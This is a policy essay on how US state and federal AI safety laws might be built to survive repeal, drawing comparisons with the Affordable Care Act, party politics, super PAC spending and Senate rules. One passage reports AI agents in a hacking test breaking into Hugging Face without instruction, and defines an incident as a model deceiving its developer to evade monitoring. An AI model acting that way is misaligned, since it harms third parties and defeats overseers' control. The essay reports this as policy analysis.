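Parents' groups have been effective advocates on other issues. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, helped build a national campaign for stricter laws in response to scattered deaths. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides have testified before Congress and sued developers. But the frontier laws cover disasters that hurt more than 50 people at once, so repealing them would not affect most of what these parents are campaigning about.

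A legislature could put child protection, job protection and catastrophic risk in one law and give all these groups a reason to defend it. The broader law would have more supporters but also more opponents. It might also fare like the ACA, where groups defended the parts that benefited them and accepted the loss of others. Legislators under pressure could keep the popular rules on children's chatbots and drop the audits.

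### The benefit nobody notices

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that people would not notice losing the protection of an AI safety law. If the law works, there are fewer accidents, and opponents can say it was never needed. The threat of repeal rallied support for the ACA in 2018 because people knew, or were learning, what they could lose. If a legislature repealed an AI safety law, no one would be notified of losing a benefit.

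Supporters can reply that accidents and near misses will make the risk visible. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, although they had not been instructed to attack the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

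It is less clear that the break-in has strengthened the laws. The Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor on June 26, about two weeks before the attack, so the attack did not help pass the only state law that requires audits. SB 813 did become law afterwards. In the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney cited that week's news that AI agents "pose real threats to humanity". But a committee had approved an earlier version in April 2025, and the final law places no duty on developers.

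The break-in also exposed a weakness in how the laws define an incident. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported that the attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour met that test. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the year's most widely covered AI accident.

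The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, not through the law. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

An incident can even count against a law. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked, so an opponent could reasonably ask what it had achieved. Supporters would answer that it needs to be stronger, and voters might believe either side. Public attention to an incident also fades, while legislators can repeal the law in any later session.

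Legislators could make the risk visible more regularly. Each of the three states will publish an annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will combine incidents without identifying the companies involved. If they instead named the company and described what happened in each incident, journalists and advocacy groups would have something to follow every year. But developers might then report less, and a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. Delaying publication would reduce the second problem.

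### Designs that would create stronger defenders

The ACA's late start helped its opponents, which is a reason to start an AI law's duties quickly. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection can start almost at once, but audits are harder to rush. If every large developer had to find an auditor within months, many would get poor audits, which would seem to confirm the Chamber's complaint in the law's first years. A legislature could begin with the two or three largest developers and add the others as auditors gain experience. Audit firms would then have paying customers earlier without taking on more work than they can handle.

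Dedicated funding can protect an agency from a legislature that would rather cut its budget than repeal the law it enforces, depending on how the funding is designed. AB 1405 puts auditors' registration fees in a special fund, but the agency can spend the money only when the legislature appropriates it, so a hostile legislature could still withhold it. The Food and Drug Administration has relied on company fees since 1992, and because those fees expire every five years, drug companies get a regular chance to negotiate over how fast it reviews their products. A permanent fee set by formula would give AI developers fewer such chances, but it would also make a careless or captured agency harder to correct.

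Payments to the public would come closest to giving an AI safety law a constituency like the ACA's. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and when Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, the size of the payment became one of the main issues in state politics. A national AI dividend of $100 a year for each of roughly 260 million adults would cost $26 billion annually, and most voters would notice if it stopped.

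The dividend could be bad for safety, though. If it were funded by a tax on AI companies' revenue, every delayed release would shrink the payment, giving people a reason to oppose the delays that a safety law is supposed to make possible. Funding it from general taxes would avoid this but leave it with little connection to AI safety. Congress could also keep the dividend and repeal the audits. This would be hard to stop because the two do not depend on each other the way the ACA's tax credits and insurance rules do.

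A compensation fund would be more closely connected to the risk. Developers would pay into it, and hospitals, small businesses and others could claim when an AI system attacked them. Firms that now have nothing to lose from repeal would have a good reason to oppose it. Some might neglect their own security if they expected compensation, so the fund should probably pay only part of each loss. The fund would also need investigators to establish which model was responsible, and their findings would help prevent further attacks.

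Letting victims sue developers for breaking the law would give another well-organised group, trial lawyers, a reason to defend it. New York and Illinois rule out such lawsuits by statute, and California leaves the penalties to its attorney general. Lawsuits would raise the cost of ignoring a law whose fines are trivial for the largest companies. They would also give developers more reason to fight the law, and to avoid putting doubts about a model in writing, where a court might later read them.

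A small change to the Illinois audits may offer the best balance. Developers could pay into a common pool, and the state could choose the auditor and pay from the pool. Audit firms would still lose their income if the law ended, so they would still want to defend it, but they would no longer need to please the companies they audit. The state could pay them to test the models as well as check the paperwork. But developers would object to letting auditors chosen by the government examine their most valuable secrets, and an agency with little technical knowledge might choose badly. Audit firms would also remain a small constituency, defending the law against some of the richest companies in the world.

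## Whether one party could pass and keep an AI safety law

Few people would be likely to fight for an AI safety law, so its survival would depend heavily on how badly its opponents wanted to repeal it. Congressional Republicans had been nearly united against the ACA, but in late 2026 they were still divided on AI safety, although the two parties' positions had begun to diverge.

### How far the parties have divided

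Democrats govern all three states that have passed the main AI safety laws, but no Republican in California's Senate voted against an early version of that state's law, SB 53. The vote was 37–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). After legislators amended the bill, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members voting for it, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the Senate's vote on the final text as 29–8. LegiScan's "partisan bill" label refers to the bill's two sponsors, both Democrats, not to the votes.

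In Utah a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, wrote a bill much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Other issues may explain his victory, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

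Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. The table draws on three polls from 2026. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed adults nationally in October, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covered likely voters in Georgia in the same month. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute.

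| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should have to test models for safety before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| The government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
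| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| There is a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

The parties agree most about specific rules, but people who support a rule may still oppose the law that contains it. Many Republicans liked the ACA's protections for sick people but not the law itself. Republicans who like the idea of an off switch could likewise turn against a Democratic law that required one.

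Views of the industry and the government already differ more by party. Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar change in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Part of this shift is probably a reaction to who is president, so it could reverse after the next election.

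Neither party is widely seen as better on AI yet. In the October poll, 26% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. The parties had been about even in April.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with a federal law. In 2025 Republicans' reconciliation bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So almost every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating AI. Some may have done so to protect state powers in general or laws on child safety, not because they wanted safety rules for frontier models.

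After that defeat, the Trump administration tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

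None of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But a state may back down before a court decides. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, though the suits may not have been the only reason.

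Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the month he returned to office. Congress didn't have to vote, so the order's supporters had no chance to save it by lobbying legislators. Trump's successor can revoke his order against state AI laws in the same way.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is even weaker. It is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the companies would "self-police". A future government would have nothing to repeal, and a company could abandon the accord without breaking the law.

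### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

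| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races.

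Their main contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the campaign against him angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

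Both networks support candidates from each party, which gives politicians some room to choose a side on AI without breaking with their party. But much of the industry's other money went to Republicans. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while many Democrats won by campaigning against the industry. If this continues, each party will have its own donors and voters to satisfy on AI, and compromise will be harder.

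The public was also angry about more than safety. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People can see a data centre being built and may blame it for their electricity bill. A party could win their votes by restricting data centres without ever passing a rule about testing models.

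### What the new Congress could pass

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House as of December 1, larger than first reported. Even with every Democrat in favour, an ordinary bill would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so Democrats probably cannot enact a strict federal law alone before 2029.

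The leading bill began with support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and its five original co-sponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require the largest developers to commission independent audits and report safety incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In return, states could not impose their own new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers.

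After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new version, which she outlined on November 19, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an arrangement called floor pre-emption. It would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

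Trahan therefore faces a choice like the one Max Baucus faced in 2009, except that she started with a Republican partner and could lose him. The industry's top priority for a federal law is national pre-emption. Giving up pre-emption preserves stronger state laws but gives Republicans less reason to vote for the bill.

Other proposals show the same tension. Crowell & Moring lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. The bill would go much further than the FRONTIER Act, but neither lead sponsor is a Republican. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Democrat. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill that would make AI developers liable for hacking by their agents. More than two dozen House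 members have also joined a new AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties.

So far the two parties have agreed more easily on building infrastructure than on AI safety. On November 20 the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill to speed up permits for projects on federal land, including data centres. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports that 14 Democrats and one independent joined most Republicans in favour.

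### What a simple majority can and cannot do

A party that wins the presidency and both chambers in 2028 would still have to get past the Senate's 60-vote rule. Reconciliation avoids that rule and can be used for spending and taxes, which were the core of the ACA. An AI safety law would consist mostly of duties. The Byrd Rule would probably exclude a requirement to test a model or report an accident, since neither has much to do with the budget.

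| Part of an AI safety law | Could a simple majority pass it through reconciliation? | Could a simple majority undo it the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to test, report and hire auditors | Probably not | Probably not |
| Fines for breaking those duties | Perhaps, but they need duties to enforce | Probably, by setting them to zero |
| Money for the agency that enforces the law | Probably | Probably |
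| A tax on AI developers | Probably | Probably |

A party could try to write a safety requirement as a tax, for example by charging AI developers 2% of their revenue unless an approved auditor had tested their models. The individual mandate worked in a similar way, but Democrats did not pass it through reconciliation, so it doesn't show that such a tax would survive a Byrd Rule objection. The Senate parliamentarian might well decide that the tax's real purpose was regulation.

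The same rule would later protect a requirement to test AI models from repeal, as it protected the ACA's rules for insurers in 2017. In theory, an AI safety law that passed the Senate would be harder to repeal than the Medicaid expansion.

Opponents of an AI safety law could largely disable it without repealing it. They could set the fines to zero, as Congress did with the ACA's mandate penalty, and cut the agency's budget. The duties would remain in the statute, but a company could ignore them with little consequence. The ACA's exchanges could rely on tax credits to keep people enrolled after the mandate penalty was gone, but an AI safety law has no second provision that would give companies a reason to comply.

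The Senate majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule for ordinary bills. One party could then pass the whole law, including its duties, but the next majority could repeal it just as easily.

### The case for acting alone

Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, comes close to arguing for one-party action. He said after the election that the "House Democratic majority must make it a top priority" to protect people from "AI billionaires". He neither called for refusing Republican help nor suggested waiting for it.

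The best reason to act quickly is that the opportunity may not last. Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat less than a month after the Senate passed the ACA. Voters are worried about AI now and may not be in three years. Democrats lost seats because they voted for the ACA, but a vote to regulate AI looks popular. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

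This argument is weak for Congress in 2027 because Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass. House Democrats could still pass a strict bill to show what they would do under a Democratic president. But Republicans' repeal votes under Obama poorly predicted how they voted once repeal could become law, and the same could be true of Democrats' votes on AI.

Democrats can, however, pass AI safety laws without Republican votes in states they fully control. Lau and colleagues report that the party won full control of six more state governments in November. Because the largest developers operate nationally, laws in a few big states can affect the whole industry.

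Supporters of a party-line law can also hope that opponents will accept it once it is in force, as Republicans accepted Medicare. The ACA shows that they can't count on this, although AI companies that already do much of what the state laws require might accept the law sooner than politicians do.

Even if opponents never accept the law, an attack on it might rally support, as the repeal bills of 2017 did for the ACA. AI policy has already had a few small backlashes of this kind. In June 2026, when a House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The campaign against Bores mobilised safety advocates and cost Leading the Future a large donation. But these backlashes came from legislators defending their own powers and people who already cared about AI, not from ordinary voters afraid of losing a benefit.

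### The case against acting alone

Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that its supporters should build a broad coalition. He speaks for donors who want light regulation, and a rule that every bill needs Republican votes would suit them. But he is right that most provisions of a safety law would need 60 votes.

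The more serious objection is that a party-line vote gives the other party a reason to repeal the law. Republicans such as Fiefia and Hawley now support some regulation of AI. If Democrats passed a law without them, Republican candidates might have to promise repeal to win their primaries, and Republicans who support regulation would have to choose between it and their party. The ACA's history suggests that most would choose their party.

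Defenders of one-party action can answer that Baucus's long search for Republican votes failed, and that no study has shown that a party-line vote itself shortens a law's life. But that answer is stronger for health care, which had divided the parties for decades, than for AI safety, where a party-line vote might help create the division.

Enforcement is a second difficulty. The ACA's tax credits rise by formula even when the president dislikes the law. The FRONTIER Act's strongest power belongs to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire and who could choose never to use it. A president could also threaten to suspend the models of companies that displeased him. Bipartisan support would not remove this problem, though members who had voted for the law might complain more loudly if a president of their own party ignored it. Floor pre-emption, which leaves stronger state laws in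 place, would help more because state attorneys general could keep enforcing those laws.

Perhaps the strongest argument against acting alone is that an AI safety law will need frequent amendment. The ACA needed a four-word correction, and Republicans in Congress would not agree to it. AI rules will go out of date much faster. The FRONTIER Act was only four months old when Trahan proposed new duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia objects to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

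For example, the FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the threshold. A new company could then build an equally dangerous model without having to report to the government, and a hostile Congress could keep the law from covering it by not lowering the threshold.

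Congress could keep the law from going out of date by letting an agency change the tests and the threshold for coverage. But the agency would answer to the president, so a hostile administration could raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. A sunset clause would force Congress to revisit the rules, but they would expire if Congress failed to renew them, as happened with the ACA's enhanced premium tax credits.

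Floor pre-emption would partly solve this problem, since states could update their own laws even when Congress didn't update the federal one. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a national standard to prevent. His objection has some merit, but a single standard that Congress cannot agree to update would be worse for safety than a few state laws that legislators can still change.
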